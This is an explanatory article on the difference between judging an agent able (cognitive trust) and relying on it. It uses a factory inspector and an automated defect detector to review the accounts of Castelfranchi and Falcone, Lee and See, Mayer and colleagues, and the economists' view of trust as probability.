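# Cognitive trust and reliance: judging that an agent can do a task, and deciding to depend on it

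## The difference between judging an agent able and relying on it

Cognitive trust is one agent's subjective evaluation of another agent's ability to complete a task. Either agent may be a person or a machine. Reliance is behaviour, such as handing the task over, taking the other agent's advice, or no longer checking its work. Organisation theorists, psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have studied how cognitive trust leads to reliance. This matters in practice for automation because people sometimes leave a job to a machine that cannot do it and sometimes refuse to use one that can.

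Suppose an inspector at the end of a factory line must keep cracked metal castings from reaching the customer. The inspector can pick up and examine each part, which is slow, or leave the parts to an automated defect detector, a camera with software that diverts any casting it classifies as cracked. After some months, the inspector might conclude that the detector seldom misses a crack but rejects a fair number of sound parts. That opinion is distinct from how many castings the inspector lets past without checking them, which an observer could count without knowing the opinion.

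Circumstances can change how much an inspector relies on the detector without changing their opinion of it. An inspector who thinks highly of the detector may still examine every casting because the customer's contract demands it. Another may think poorly of it but leave a whole batch to it on a night when the line runs too fast for manual inspection.

In *Measurement of human trust in a hybrid inspection system*, Jiang, Khasawneh and colleagues (2004) studied inspection work shared by a person and an automated system, and compared the effects of two kinds of error, missed defects and false alarms. People's trust ratings depended on which kind of error the system made. The results also suggested that these ratings, together with the properties of the system, can predict which functions go to the person and which to the machine. For trust to predict the division of work, the two must be distinct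 and measured separately.

People may avoid relying on an agent they think able and rely on one they think error-prone. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight computer science graduate students about getting help with their studies. The students thought their teaching assistants were knowledgeable but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. They thought AI systems were error-prone but used them heavily, because they could ask a chatbot at two in the morning without being judged. One admitted to using AI "way more than I probably should". Eight people's accounts of their own habits cannot show how common this pattern is, but they do show that it occurs, for reasons that have little to do with ability.

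### One word, four meanings

*Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik, 2019) develops a formal logic for checking statements about trust between agents, human or robotic. It defines trust as agent A's subjective evaluation of whether agent B can carry out a given task, an evaluation that "may lead to a decision by A to rely on B". A forms this evaluation from past experience, social norms and personal preferences, and may be mistaken. Because the definition says only that trust "may" lead to reliance, the inspector can trust the detector without deciding to leave the castings to it.

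This usage is hard to maintain, and Huang and colleagues do not always keep to it. When they discuss automation a few pages later, they describe trust as delegating responsibility to the autonomous system and being willing to accept risk, which are part of deciding and acting rather than judging. They also note that the literature has treated trust as a belief, an attitude, an intention and a behaviour, and examples of all four are easy to find.

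The sociologist Diego Gambetta gave a well-known account of trust as a belief in 1988, which *The practice of trust* quotes. On his account, we trust someone when we believe they are likely enough to help us, or at least not harm us, that we would consider cooperating with them. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that much later work on people and machines starts from, defines trust as an attitude towards an agent, namely that it will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Several of the definitions it collects from other fields treat trust as an intention. Moorman, Deshpande and Zaltman wrote in 1993 of a "willingness to rely on an exchange partner in whom one has confidence", and the most widely used definition in organisation theory describes a willingness to be vulnerable. Lai and Tan treated trust as behaviour in a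 2019 experiment, measuring it as the percentage of cases in which people went along with a machine's prediction.

The inspector's belief is that the detector probably catches the cracks, and the attitude is a general confidence in it. The intention is to leave tonight's batch to the detector, and the behaviour is letting the batch pass without examining it.

Using the word "trust" for both judging an agent able and relying on it can make compatible findings seem to conflict. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from research on explainable AI, which tries to make the workings of AI systems understandable to the people who use them. Lai and Tan asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from deceptive ones and reported that certain explanations of the machine's predictions increased trust, which they measured by counting how often people followed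 the predictions. Cheng and colleagues showed people the inner workings of an algorithm for university admissions and reported that understanding improved but trust, measured with a questionnaire, did not change. Both results could be right, since people can follow a machine more often without thinking any better of it. Scharowski and colleagues warn that researchers who use only a questionnaire may wrongly assume that people will use the system, while those who record only use may wrongly infer that people trust it.

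### From belief to behaviour

Decades earlier, social psychologists had similarly found that people's stated attitudes often failed to predict their behaviour. In 1934 Richard LaPiere reported that he had travelled across the United States with a young Chinese couple, and that almost every hotel and restaurant had served them courteously. When he later wrote to the same establishments to ask whether they would accept Chinese guests, nearly all that replied said no. In 1969 Allan Wicker reviewed the research and found that correlations between attitudes and behaviour rarely exceeded .30 and were often close to zero. He came close to recommending that psychologists give up the concept of attitude.

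Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein kept the concept and worked out the steps between what a person thinks and what the person does. *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior* (Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues, 2021) sets out the mature version, which begins with beliefs about the likely consequences of an act. For example, the inspector may believe that leaving tonight's castings to the detector will save two hours and will probably not let a cracked one through. Such beliefs, weighted by how good or bad the consequences seem, add up to a favourable or unfavourable attitude towards the act. This attitude combines with perceived social pressure (what the foreman and the other inspectors would think) and perceived control (the person's sense of having the skill, resources and opportunity to do it) to produce an intention. The intention produces the behaviour, more dependably when the person really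 does have control over it. The theory is one of "reasoned action" only in the sense that the later steps follow reasonably from the person's beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are accurate.

Lee and See adopt a shorter form of this chain. Beliefs about the automation come from experience and other available information, trust is the attitude based on those beliefs, an intention to rely may follow, and reliance is the final behaviour. They rightly keep trust separate from intention and behaviour, because behaviour has many causes, including the operator's workload, situation awareness and self-confidence. A researcher who infers trust from behaviour will mistake the effects of these for trust. An operator may trust the automation and intend to use it, but still not use it because there is no time to switch it on, or because switching it on takes more effort than it saves. In the factory,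 a researcher using a purely behavioural measure would wrongly classify the inspector who lets a batch through because the line is too fast as trusting.

This borrowing leaves a gap, because the attitude in Ajzen and Fishbein's chain is towards an act, while trust as Lee and See define it is an attitude about an agent. Ajzen and colleagues report a meta-analysis of eight studies that varied only this factor, in which attitudes towards a specific behaviour correlated with that behaviour at .54 and general attitudes towards the object concerned correlated with it at .13. General attitudes are much better at predicting behaviour over many acts. In a study of religiosity, attitudes towards religion were typically poor predictors of any single religious act, but correlated at between .61 and .71 with a total taken over a hundred of them. If trust in a machine works like other general attitudes,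 the inspector's opinion of the detector should predict how the inspector treats it over a year much better than it predicts what happens to one batch on one night. The theory would then predict a weak link between trust and a single act of reliance, so finding one would not show that trust has no effect.

Researchers also differ on whether judging an agent able is part of trust or comes before it. Huang and colleagues seem to define trust as a belief, or a bundle of beliefs, which Lee and See would place one step before trust. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) doubt that anyone can draw that line sharply. Questionnaires routinely combine questions about whether people trust a system with questions about whether it is reliable, and an assessment of performance can itself reasonably be called trust. Still, ratings of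 a system's ability do not correlate perfectly with ratings of trust in it, so the two are not quite the same. (Everett and colleagues also note that "cognitive trust" can mean trust based on evidence rather than feeling.) This question matters little for separating judgement from reliance, because the belief about ability and the attitude of trust both come before the intention to rely, and both can exist without the act of relying.

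Recent research has largely kept this distinction. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of studies of people making decisions with AI advice, describes trust as a subjective perception and reliance as observable behaviour. It notes that someone may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) follows Lee and See directly. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) defines trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability, but also treats reliance as acting on the advice. The remaining disagreement is nearly all about the meaning of trust, since all three papers use "reliance" in much the same sense.

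### Truster, trustee and task

The truster (sometimes spelled "trustor") is the agent who evaluates and may then rely. The trustee is the person or machine being evaluated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* describes trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property, which a trustee can have without anyone noticing. Everett and colleagues therefore distinguish actual from perceived trustworthiness. A detector that misses one crack in a thousand is trustworthy for finding cracks even if the inspector, remembering a bad first week, thinks it useless. Improving the detector will raise the inspector's opinion of it only if the inspector sees some sign of the change.

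Psychologists and engineers use "reliance" to mean the behaviour of letting an outcome depend on the trustee. Philosophers may mean something closer to planning. In Richard Holton's account, for example, to rely on something happening is to plan around the supposition that it will. Many philosophers also count trust as a kind of reliance with some extra ingredient.

The third term is the task. Trust usually takes the form given by the political theorist Russell Hardin, "A trusts B to do X", though people also say that they trust someone without naming a task. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of trusting a neighbour to water your plants while you are away but not to look after your daughter. Most philosophers hold that this three-place trust, between two parties and a task, is the basic kind, and that trusting someone in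 general derives from it. Katherine Hawley, for instance, analyses general trust as relying on a person to fulfil whatever commitments they may have.

Paul Faulkner objects to treating trust as a three-place relation, in which one party trusts another to do something. He argues that an infant trusts its mother without having any task in mind, so plain trust in a person must come first. Jacopo Domenicucci and Holton add that nobody explains love or friendship through a three-place relation, and that trust may resemble them. These are fair points about trust in the broad sense, but they apply much less to cognitive trust, because judging an agent able means judging it able to do something. The infant may well trust its mother, but it is hardly assessing her competence at a task.

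Survey results show that the third term matters. Everett and colleagues cite a global survey of 48,340 people in which almost half said they were willing to trust AI overall, but respondents trusted AI in healthcare more than generative AI or AI that manages staff. They suggest replacing the question "Do people trust AI?" with "Trust which AI to do what?" Trust can also differ between the functions of a single machine. Lee and See call the degree to which a person's trust distinguishes between a system's functions and modes its functional specificity. An inspector whose trust has low functional specificity holds one opinion of the whole detector, while one whose trust is more specific might rely on it for surface cracks, knowing that it finds them well, but check for hollow spots inside a casting, which a camera cannot see, by tapping each part and listening or by sending it for an X-ray.

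## What the truster evaluates: ability, willingness and circumstances

An inspector who hands the night's batch of castings to a colleague has to judge more than whether the colleague can recognise a crack. The colleague may have a good eye but not intend to look at every part, or the lamps may fail and make a careful inspection impossible. In *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), of Italy's National Research Council, break this judgement down into separate beliefs. Their theory became a standard reference for computer scientists who study systems of interacting software agents.

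### Seven beliefs

In this theory, only an agent with goals can trust, because trust always concerns something the truster wants. Here the inspector wants no cracked casting to reach the customer. The competence belief is that the trustee can do what this goal requires, which in this case means that the colleague can tell a crack from a scratch. The disposition belief is that the trustee will in fact do it. A skilled inspector who sleeps through the night shift is competent but will not do the work.

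The dependence belief concerns the truster's own position. Under strong dependence, the truster needs the trustee, as when the inspector cannot be at the plant at night and nobody but the colleague will examine the batch. Under weak dependence, the truster could do the task alone but thinks it better to rely on the trustee, like an inspector who could stay late but would rather go home. A truster who believes neither has no reason to hand the task over, however good the colleague is.

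The fulfilment belief is that the goal will be achieved, in this case thanks to the trustee. Castelfranchi and Falcone call this "trust that", and point out that it can exist without trust in anyone. A customer who doesn't know how the plant checks its castings may still confidently expect them to be sound.

The remaining beliefs are about the trustee's mind. The willingness belief is that the colleague has decided to examine the castings and intends to do so. The persistence belief is that this intention will last, which requires that no conflicting duty pulls the colleague away and that the colleague doesn't tend to change plans without warning. The self-confidence belief is that the colleague knows they can do the job. The inspector can hold the competence belief without this one. They may think a newcomer is able but hesitate to rely on them because the newcomer doubts their own ability.

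The seven beliefs overlap. Disposition amounts to willingness and persistence in an agent that has intentions, and fulfilment more or less follows from the other beliefs if circumstances are favourable.

Several of these beliefs still apply when the trustee is a machine. In *Principles of trust for MAS* (multi-agent systems), Castelfranchi and Falcone (1998) started from reliance on objects and tools and worked up to trust between people. For the automated defect detector, competence, dependence and fulfilment apply unchanged. Disposition becomes the belief that the detector will actually run tonight, in the right mode, without freezing halfway through the batch. Willingness and persistence do not apply literally, because the detector does not decide to do anything. The closest equivalent to persistence is the belief that the machine's performance will not drift as the camera ages, which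 is a belief about engineering. Self-confidence does not apply either, although some detectors attach a confidence score to each classification, which an inspector can consult much as they might ask a colleague how sure they are.

Willingness is harder to define for software that acts on its own initiative. In *A minimal logic of trust*, Herzig reduces the theory to four conditions. The truster has a goal, and believes that the trustee's action would achieve it, that the trustee is able to perform the action, and that the trustee is willing to. The trustee may be human or artificial, so willingness can't require a mind. Herzig counts an agent as willing to perform an act if it attempts to change whatever the act changes and does not attempt to change anything the act leaves alone. For example, a program that tries to turn the heating on and does not try to open the window is willing, in this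 sense, to heat the room with the window shut.

Herzig's example is a French contact-tracing app from the COVID-19 pandemic. A user may trust it to store contacts lasting fifteen minutes or more, and also trust it not to reveal the user's position to the police. The second kind of trust rests on a belief about what the app will do, not on a belief that it is unable to send the position, since it might well be able to. It probably also rests on a belief about what the app's makers intend. Herzig notes that when people speak of trustworthy AI, the trustees include the designers of the algorithms and the platforms that use them. The belief about willingness is then about the people behind the machine rather than the machine itself.

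### Trust in the agent and trust in the circumstances

Castelfranchi and Falcone separate internal trust, which concerns the trustee's own powers and motives, from external trust, which concerns the conditions the trustee will meet, namely opportunities, resources, and the absence of obstacles and interference. The truster's confidence in the final result depends on both. Someone who says of a friend "I completely trust him but he cannot succeed" has high internal trust and hardly any external trust. Someone who thinks a job is easy but still would not give it to a particular person has high external trust and hardly any internal trust.

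Economists have tended to draw the boundary of trust more narrowly. Furlong, in *The Conceptualization of 'Trust' in Economic Thought*, distinguishes uncertainty about what other people will choose to do from uncertainty about "acts of nature", and ties trust to the former. On this view, circumstances matter through their effect on the trustee's motives. Furlong quotes the economist Partha Dasgupta, who observed that trusting a person to keep their word requires some knowledge of the occasion as well as of their character, because strong enough incentives will lead even a trustworthy person to break it. A failed lamp, however, stops the colleague from doing the task whatever their motives, and an inspector who wants sound castings has to allow for that too.

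The line between internal and external trust is not sharp. Castelfranchi and Falcone count the ability to recognise, exploit and create opportunities as part of internal trust, as when a resourceful colleague keeps a torch in their locker. Their earlier paper denied that an evaluation of opportunities is really about the trustee. *A non-reductionist Approach to Trust* (Castelfranchi, Falcone and Lorini, 2009) instead lists the trustee's opportunity to accomplish the task among the trustee's own properties, next to skill and willingness. Herzig's logic has no separate condition for opportunity. It requires the truster to believe that the trustee's action would secure the goal whatever anyone else attempted, which makes freedom from interference all-or-nothing.

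Internal and external trust can make up for each other. A truster needs less confidence in the trustee when the surroundings are safe, and can accept worse surroundings and less monitoring when that confidence is high. Castelfranchi and Falcone object to the common description of contracts and surveillance as substitutes for trust, because it equates trust with its internal part. On their account, a buyer who deals with an unknown seller because the payment system guarantees a refund is also trusting, but mostly trusts the system.

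### The degree of trust as a product

The theory also assigns trust a quantity, between 0 and 1, computed from how credible the truster finds each of the relevant beliefs:

degree of trust = opportunity × ability × actual performance

actual performance = intention × persistence

Opportunity stands for the belief that conditions will allow the trustee to act and reach the goal. Ability stands for the belief that the trustee is competent, and actual performance stands for the belief that the trustee will do the task. The second line applies only to trustees with intentions.

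Suppose the inspector puts the credibility of good working conditions at 0.9 and that of the colleague's ability at 0.8. The inspector is 0.875 confident that the colleague intends to check every casting and 0.8 confident that the intention will last the night, which gives 0.875 × 0.8 = 0.7 for actual performance. The degree of trust is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504, so the inspector is fairly confident about each part but only about 50% confident overall. Averaging the three figures would have given 0.8, which is much too high if all three conditions have to hold.

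Only some of the seven beliefs appear in the formula. Dependence is left out because it gives the truster a reason to delegate but is not evidence that the trustee will succeed. Fulfilment is not a factor because it is roughly what the product estimates. Self-confidence has no term of its own either, though a colleague's self-doubt would presumably show up as weaker intention or persistence.

The same total can arise in quite different ways. The figures below describe two colleagues, either of whom might take the night shift.

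| Colleague and conditions | Opportunity | Ability | Actual performance | Degree of trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veteran, line running too fast | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.502 |
| Trainee, line at normal speed | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.505 |

The last column alone does not distinguish the veteran from the trainee, but they need different help. Training the veteran would achieve almost nothing, since even perfect ability would raise the total only to 0.523. Slowing the line until opportunity reaches 0.80 would raise it to 0.730. The trainee would benefit more from training, which would bring the total to 0.731 if it raised ability to 0.81, whereas perfect conditions would bring it only to 0.532. A skilled colleague on a well-run line who could not be bothered to look would need a reason to make the effort.

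Castelfranchi and Falcone's main practical argument for keeping the components of trust apart is that the remedy depends on whether the weakness is external or internal. An external weakness requires preventing interference and setting up guarantees, rules and infrastructure, while an internal one requires work on the trustee's competence, motivation or self-confidence.

### Are the factors independent?

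Multiplying the factors gives the probability of success only if they are independent, meaning that learning about one would not change the truster's estimate of the others. Castelfranchi and Falcone explicitly assume this, but they also give reasons to doubt it in the same paper. They write that a truster who has confidence in the trustee's powers will also expect the trustee to create opportunities and deal with outside problems, so high internal trust raises external trust. An assessment of the surroundings may also change the truster's opinion of whether this trustee could cope with them.

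Assuming that the three kinds of failure are independent can change the truster's decision. Suppose the credibilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 are plain probabilities. If the failures coincide as much as possible, so that the nights with bad lamps are also nights when the colleague cannot cope and does not try, everything goes right with probability 0.7, the smallest of the three. If the failures never coincide, their probabilities add up to 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.6, and everything goes right with probability 0.4. The figure of 0.504, which assumes independence, lies between these extremes. A truster could reasonably rely on the colleague at 0.7 and refuse at 0.4.

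The truster can instead read each figure as conditional on those before it: the probability that conditions are right, the probability that the colleague is able to do the job in those conditions, and the probability that they will do it given both. The product is then exact by the rules of probability, even if the factors are not independent. But the truster can no longer change one factor and hold the others still, as the remedies above did. If a slower line bored the veteran, for example, and the probability that they would do the job fell from 0.95 to 0.80, the product would rise to 0.614 rather than 0.730.

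The numbers are also hard to interpret. Castelfranchi and Falcone define credibility as expressing both the subjective probability of a fact and the truster's trust in the belief itself. An inspector may put a colleague's ability at 0.8 after seeing their work on a thousand castings, or on a hunch. A single figure that combines the estimate with the strength of the evidence for it is hard to read as a probability. Castelfranchi and Falcone also offer no data showing that people combine such beliefs by multiplying them. The formula has little support as a measure of how much someone trusts, and is most useful for laying out a judgement so that its weakest part is visible.

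### Is trust anything more than a probability?

If all these beliefs end up in one number, trust can be defined as that number, as Gambetta does. In his definition, trust is the level of subjective probability that one agent assigns to another agent's performing a particular action. A subjective probability is a person's own degree of confidence that something will happen.

Bauer (2014), in *Conceptualizing and Measuring Trust and Trustworthiness*, treats both trust and trustworthiness as probabilities. If Peter lends John 20 euros, Peter's trust is his estimate of the probability that John will return the money, and John's trustworthiness is the objective probability that he will. Trust is mistaken when the two probabilities differ. A common objection is that a person who trusts completely, with a probability of 1, would face no risk, though risk seems essential to trust. Bauer replies that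 the expectation may still be wrong, so the risk remains whether or not the truster feels it. Another common objection is that people do not calculate. He replies that the definition does not require them to be rational, and that their estimates may be systematically biased.

Working from the same definition, the economist Oliver Williamson argued in *Calculativeness, Trust, and Economic Organization* (1993) that if trust is only a calculated probability, the word adds nothing to "risk" and social scientists should mostly stop using it. One of his examples, taken from the sociologist James Coleman, concerns a Norwegian shipowner who needed £200,000 to pay an Amsterdam yard for repairs. A manager at Hambros, a London merchant bank, agreed over the telephone to lend the money, without a contract or any paperwork. Coleman described this as a clear case of trust. He also explained it as a bet,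 of the kind a rational person places when the odds of winning are better than the ratio of the possible loss to the possible gain. Williamson agreed that the loan was a calculated bet. The bank knew the shipowner better than anyone else did and had the best prospect of future business from him, so Williamson thought that bringing in trust "merely muddies the waters". He reserved the word for relations between family, friends and lovers.

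Cohen (2014), in *Genuine, non-calculative trust with calculative antecedents*, explains why anyone who accepts Gambetta's definition will find the objection hard to escape. On that definition, trust is the result of the calculation, so it cannot be a competing explanation of the loan. How the banker arrived at his estimate makes no difference. If he had lacked financial information and relied on intuition, his trust would still have been an estimate that the risk was worth taking.

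Castelfranchi and Falcone write that Williamson would be right to eliminate trust if it were only subjective probability, but they argue that it is more than that. In their example, Mr Brown is anxious because his daughter is walking home with a boy from her brother's school. He asks his son about the boy's character, upbringing and morals, rather than for the probability that the boy will assault her, because he wants information from which he can form an expectation. He does not ask about the boy's artistic talent or the colour of his car. A theory that contains only the final probability cannot explain why those facts are irrelevant and the others are not. It also cannot explain how a promise, a friendship or a training course changes the probability, or how a swindler or an advertiser raises it.

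This largely succeeds as a reply to Williamson. He claimed that an account in terms of calculated risk leaves nothing out, but it leaves out where the estimates come from and what would change them. In the abstract of a critique published in the *Journal of Trust Research*, Karpik also argues that Williamson confuses calculation with judgement, and that his argument assumes the parties have a common space for calculating and observe the same world. Furlong likewise finds that the economists' conception requires people to be able to assign a probability to any future event and to account for every relevant belief in it. Furlong thinks that if some calculations are too hard for people even when they have the information, trust is better understood as a social norm that reduces complexity.

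Craswell defended the economists' approach in a 1993 comment on Williamson, which Karpik quotes. He argued that if people always act as a calculating person would, the analyst may model them "as if" they had calculated and disregard their mental states. That is reasonable for some purposes, such as forecasting whether Hambros will lend, where a good estimate of the odds may be enough. But as Castelfranchi and Falcone say, a description is sufficient only relative to a purpose. An inspector deciding whether to retrain a colleague, slow the line or buy a better camera will get almost no help from a single figure.

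The reply is less effective against Gambetta. Bauer can accept everything in the story of Mr Brown and still hold that trust is a probability, because he treats ability, benevolence, integrity and similar qualities as causes that raise the probability, not as parts of trust. Similarly, an infection explains a fever and helps a doctor decide how to treat it, but isn't part of the fever. Cohen also insists on separating what trust is from what produces it. Castelfranchi and Falcone have shown that a theory of trust needs the beliefs, but not that trust consists of them.

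Castelfranchi and Falcone also suggest that a person might decide differently in two situations with the same overall probability of success, depending on whether the doubt is about the trustee or the circumstances. An inspector might accept a 0.5 chance of success with the veteran on the fast line but refuse the same chance with the trainee. If so, the overall probability alone could neither predict nor explain reliance. They offer this only as a possibility, citing differences in personality and in rules of thumb, and give no evidence for it. A defender of the probability view could also reply that the two failures differ in how bad they are, since most people mind a person's failure more than a lamp's. But to predict reliance on that basis, the analyst would still need to know which kind of failure the truster has in mind, and therefore what the truster believes about the trustee and the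 circumstances separately.

Cohen instead defines trust as relying on someone because of their commitment to act. A banker who lends because the shipowner has given his word is trusting him rather than betting on good odds, although an observer could not tell the difference. This definition separates trust from risk-taking, but it helps little with cognitive trust, which concerns whether the trustee can do the job and can apply to trustees that make no commitments, such as a camera.

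### Where the beliefs come from

Because the beliefs differ, they draw on different evidence. Castelfranchi and Falcone argue that trust has several sources and is not just a running score of past dealings with the trustee. Personal experience is an important source, as when the inspector re-examines castings the colleague has passed. But the inspector can also watch the colleague work for ten minutes, or reason that someone who has spent years reading X-ray images will probably be good at finding flaws. The foreman may recommend the colleague, or the colleague may have a reputation throughout the plant. The inspector may also rely on a stereotype, such as that older workers are careful or that anything with a computer in it is precise.

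Evidence for one belief may be no help with another. An inspector who watches a colleague for ten minutes learns something about the colleague's skill, but very little about whether the colleague will still be looking closely at three in the morning. A reputation for diligence may be evidence of that, but not of the state of tonight's lamps. When the evidence is the foreman's word, the inspector also has to decide how far to believe the foreman, so trust in the colleague depends partly on trust in the foreman.

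Herzig distinguishes mistrust, in which the truster has no information about the trustee and tends to look for some, from distrust, in which the truster believes the trustee will act badly and tends to avoid dealing with them. The distinction is useful, but Herzig's formulas do not quite capture it. The formula for distrust requires the truster to believe that the trustee can do the task but will not. An inspector who has repeatedly seen the detector miss cracks believes it is unable to do the task, so this inspector falls under the formula for mistrust, as does one who has never seen the machine. A theory of cognitive trust needs to account for a well-informed low opinion of a trustee's ability.

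A high opinion of an agent can be well or badly informed. For Castelfranchi and Falcone, trust is well grounded when its component beliefs rest on good evidence, credible sources and sound inference. The truster need not understand how the trustee works. An inspector who has seen the detector catch cracks for months has good reason to expect it to keep doing so, even without knowing any optics. Castelfranchi and Falcone call the unwarranted part of trust faith, and add that a person with faith in the full sense not only lacks evidence but feels no need for it and does not look for it.

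Faith contributes to the degree of trust just as evidence does, so the degree alone doesn't show which of them produced it. Two inspectors might both put the detector's ability at 0.95, one after re-examining several thousand castings and the other after reading the manufacturer's brochure. If the brochure is accurate, their trust is equally correct. But when a customer sends back a cracked part, the first inspector can compare that miss with thousands of results and see whether it is out of line. The second has no results to compare it with, and may either dismiss the failure or lose confidence altogether.

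However, Castelfranchi and Falcone say a truster should stop gathering evidence when the next piece would improve the decision too little to justify the time and other resources needed to get it. An inspector who re-examined every casting the detector passed would know its miss rate almost exactly, but the detector would save the inspector no work.

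## Trust as willingness to be vulnerable

An inspector can believe that a colleague is skilled, diligent and well placed to check tonight's castings, but still be unwilling to leave the batch to them. Organisation theorists usually reserve the word "trust" for the willingness to depend on someone in this way. The standard version of this view comes from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), who wanted to explain in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* why one particular person in an organisation trusts another. They complained that earlier writers had confused trust with its causes and effects, so their diagram has separate boxes for what the truster perceives, for trust, and for what the truster then does.

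### The definition clause by clause

Mayer and colleagues define trust as one party's willingness "to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". This willingness must rest on an expectation that the other party will do a particular thing that matters to the truster, and it must hold "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party".

To be vulnerable, the truster must have something important to lose. Mayer and colleagues present this as their critical addition to Gambetta's definition, which includes probability but not loss. A visitor touring the plant might be as sure as the inspector that the colleague will find every crack. But the visitor loses nothing if a cracked part reaches the customer, so on their definition only the inspector can trust the colleague. On the cognitive definition both trust the colleague, since both judge the colleague able to do the task.

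The other party must be identifiable, and the truster must see it as acting and reacting by its own will. The truster's willingness to be vulnerable must also rest on an expectation about the trustee. A driver who hands the car keys to a robber becomes vulnerable but expects nothing good from the robber, and so does not trust the robber. The truster must expect a particular action, so the definition describes trust in its three-place form, in which one party trusts another to do something.

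The clause about monitoring is the hardest to interpret. The more natural reading is that the truster would be equally willing whether or not they could check, though it could also mean that trust exists only where they cannot. An inspector who will leave the castings to a colleague only because a supervisor walks past every half hour is not willing in this sense, but one who would leave them anyway is, even on a night when the supervisor is there. Mayer and colleagues accordingly count monitoring as a sign that the truster is not taking a risk. A questionnaire later built on the model includes a question about whether employees would be comfortable giving their supervisor a critical task even if they could not monitor the supervisor's work.

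### The boxes in the model

Three of the boxes hold the truster's perceptions of the trustee. Ability consists of the skills and competencies that give a person influence in a specific domain. A company might trust a technical expert to do analysis, for example, but not to make first contact with an important customer. Benevolence is the extent to which the truster believes the trustee wants to do them good, apart from any profit in it. A mentor, for instance, may want to help a protégé without being paid. Integrity is the truster's perception that the trustee keeps to principles the truster finds acceptable. Someone who always puts profit first is consistent, but most people will think they lack integrity.

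Earlier authors had listed between one and ten such characteristics, and Mayer and colleagues argue that these three cover most of what the longer lists contain. They note a parallel in Aristotle's *Rhetoric*, where a speaker's credibility depends on intelligence, character and goodwill.

The three perceptions can vary separately. Mayer and colleagues imagine an employee considering a possible mentor. An honest mentor who knows little about the company would not be much help. An honest and knowledgeable one might still have no attachment to the employee, who would then hesitate to admit mistakes in case the mentor used the information for the company's benefit. A well-meaning mentor with no political sense might mention the mistakes to the wrong people and damage the employee's career. A shortage of any one quality can therefore undermine trust, but Mayer and colleagues do not require all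 three to be high, and they leave open how low each can fall. An employee might trust a capable manager who treats other people badly but has always looked after this employee, or might wonder how long the favour will last. Mayer and colleagues predict that integrity matters most early in a relationship, when the truster can learn about it from third parties, and that benevolence matters more as the two get to know each other.

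A fourth box, propensity to trust, describes the truster. Propensity is a general willingness to trust other people, which Mayer and colleagues treat as a stable trait that varies with personality, upbringing and culture. It largely determines how much someone trusts a stranger, and it can also affect the decision in a doubtful case like that of the capable manager.

All four factors affect trust, but whether the truster acts on that trust also depends on perceived risk, which is the truster's estimate of likely gains and losses, leaving out anything to do with the particular trustee. The truster acts if trust exceeds perceived risk. Mayer and colleagues call this action "risk taking in relationship", and its results affect the truster's later opinion of the trustee.

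Much of what Castelfranchi and Falcone call external trust therefore falls outside trust in this model. An inspector who worries that the lamps will fail sees the night as riskier but trusts the colleague just as much. The boundary is blurred, though, because a circumstance counts towards ability in one of Mayer and colleagues' examples. They say that a change of outlook among top managers can make an employee think a mentor is less able to advance the employee's career, even if the mentor's skills have not changed.

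### Why the attitude risks nothing

"One does not need to risk anything in order to trust", Mayer and colleagues write. A supervisor may be willing to let an employee handle an important account even if no such account comes in this year. The supervisor takes a risk only by assigning the account, because the supervisor will then suffer for any mistakes. Similarly, an employee may believe that the manager will reward extra work, but takes a risk only by neglecting part of their formal job to do it. If the manager then ignores the extra work, the employee's appraisal suffers.

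In *Trust in Organizations*, a review of the field, Costa also separates trust from risk taking and warns that defining trust as risk taking confuses it with its consequence. This separation is harder to maintain in research than in theory. Mayer and colleagues want researchers to measure risk taking by what people do and trust by asking what they are willing to do, but they admit that trust is the most problematic part of the model to measure. People may not know what they are willing to do until they face the situation.

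### Cooperation, confidence and predictability

Mayer and colleagues use the same approach to distinguish trust from three things that resemble it. One is cooperation, which can occur without trust. An employee may work smoothly with a colleague they distrust because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any harm done. The employee would seem trusting to an observer, but cooperates because they see little risk.

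The sociologist Niklas Luhmann distinguished trust from confidence. A person who leaves home every morning without a weapon, and never considers taking one, is in a state of confidence. Trust involves choosing one course over others, knowing that someone may disappoint you. By this distinction, trust may turn into confidence as relying on someone becomes a habit. For example, an inspector may have thought hard about a colleague's reliability in the first month and not thought about it since. The inspector still considers the colleague able and leaves the castings to them, but may now be in a state of confidence rather than trusting them.

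Predictability alone is not enough for trust. A boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, and that is why employees keep bad news to themselves. This example counts against equating trust with the ability to forecast behaviour in general. It doesn't count against Gambetta or the cognitive definition, because both concern whether someone is likely or able to do what the truster wants, and no one expects this boss to take bad news well.

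Mayer and colleagues also exclude some risks from trust. A farmer who plants crops is betting time and money on sufficient rain, but does not trust the weather, because there is no other party to be vulnerable to. They argue that the farmer is not trusting the weather forecasters either, because forecasters do not control the rain and the farmer's opinion of their accuracy affects only the perceived risk. That is right about the rain, but the farmer may still rely on the forecasters to forecast, and can judge how able they are to do it.

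### Is perceived ability a cause of trust or its core?

The cognitive definition equates trust with the judgement that an agent is able to do a task. Mayer and colleagues treat that judgement as only one of several causes of trust, which they define as a willingness to be vulnerable. Bauer also treats ability as a cause of trust, but he defines trust as a probability estimate.

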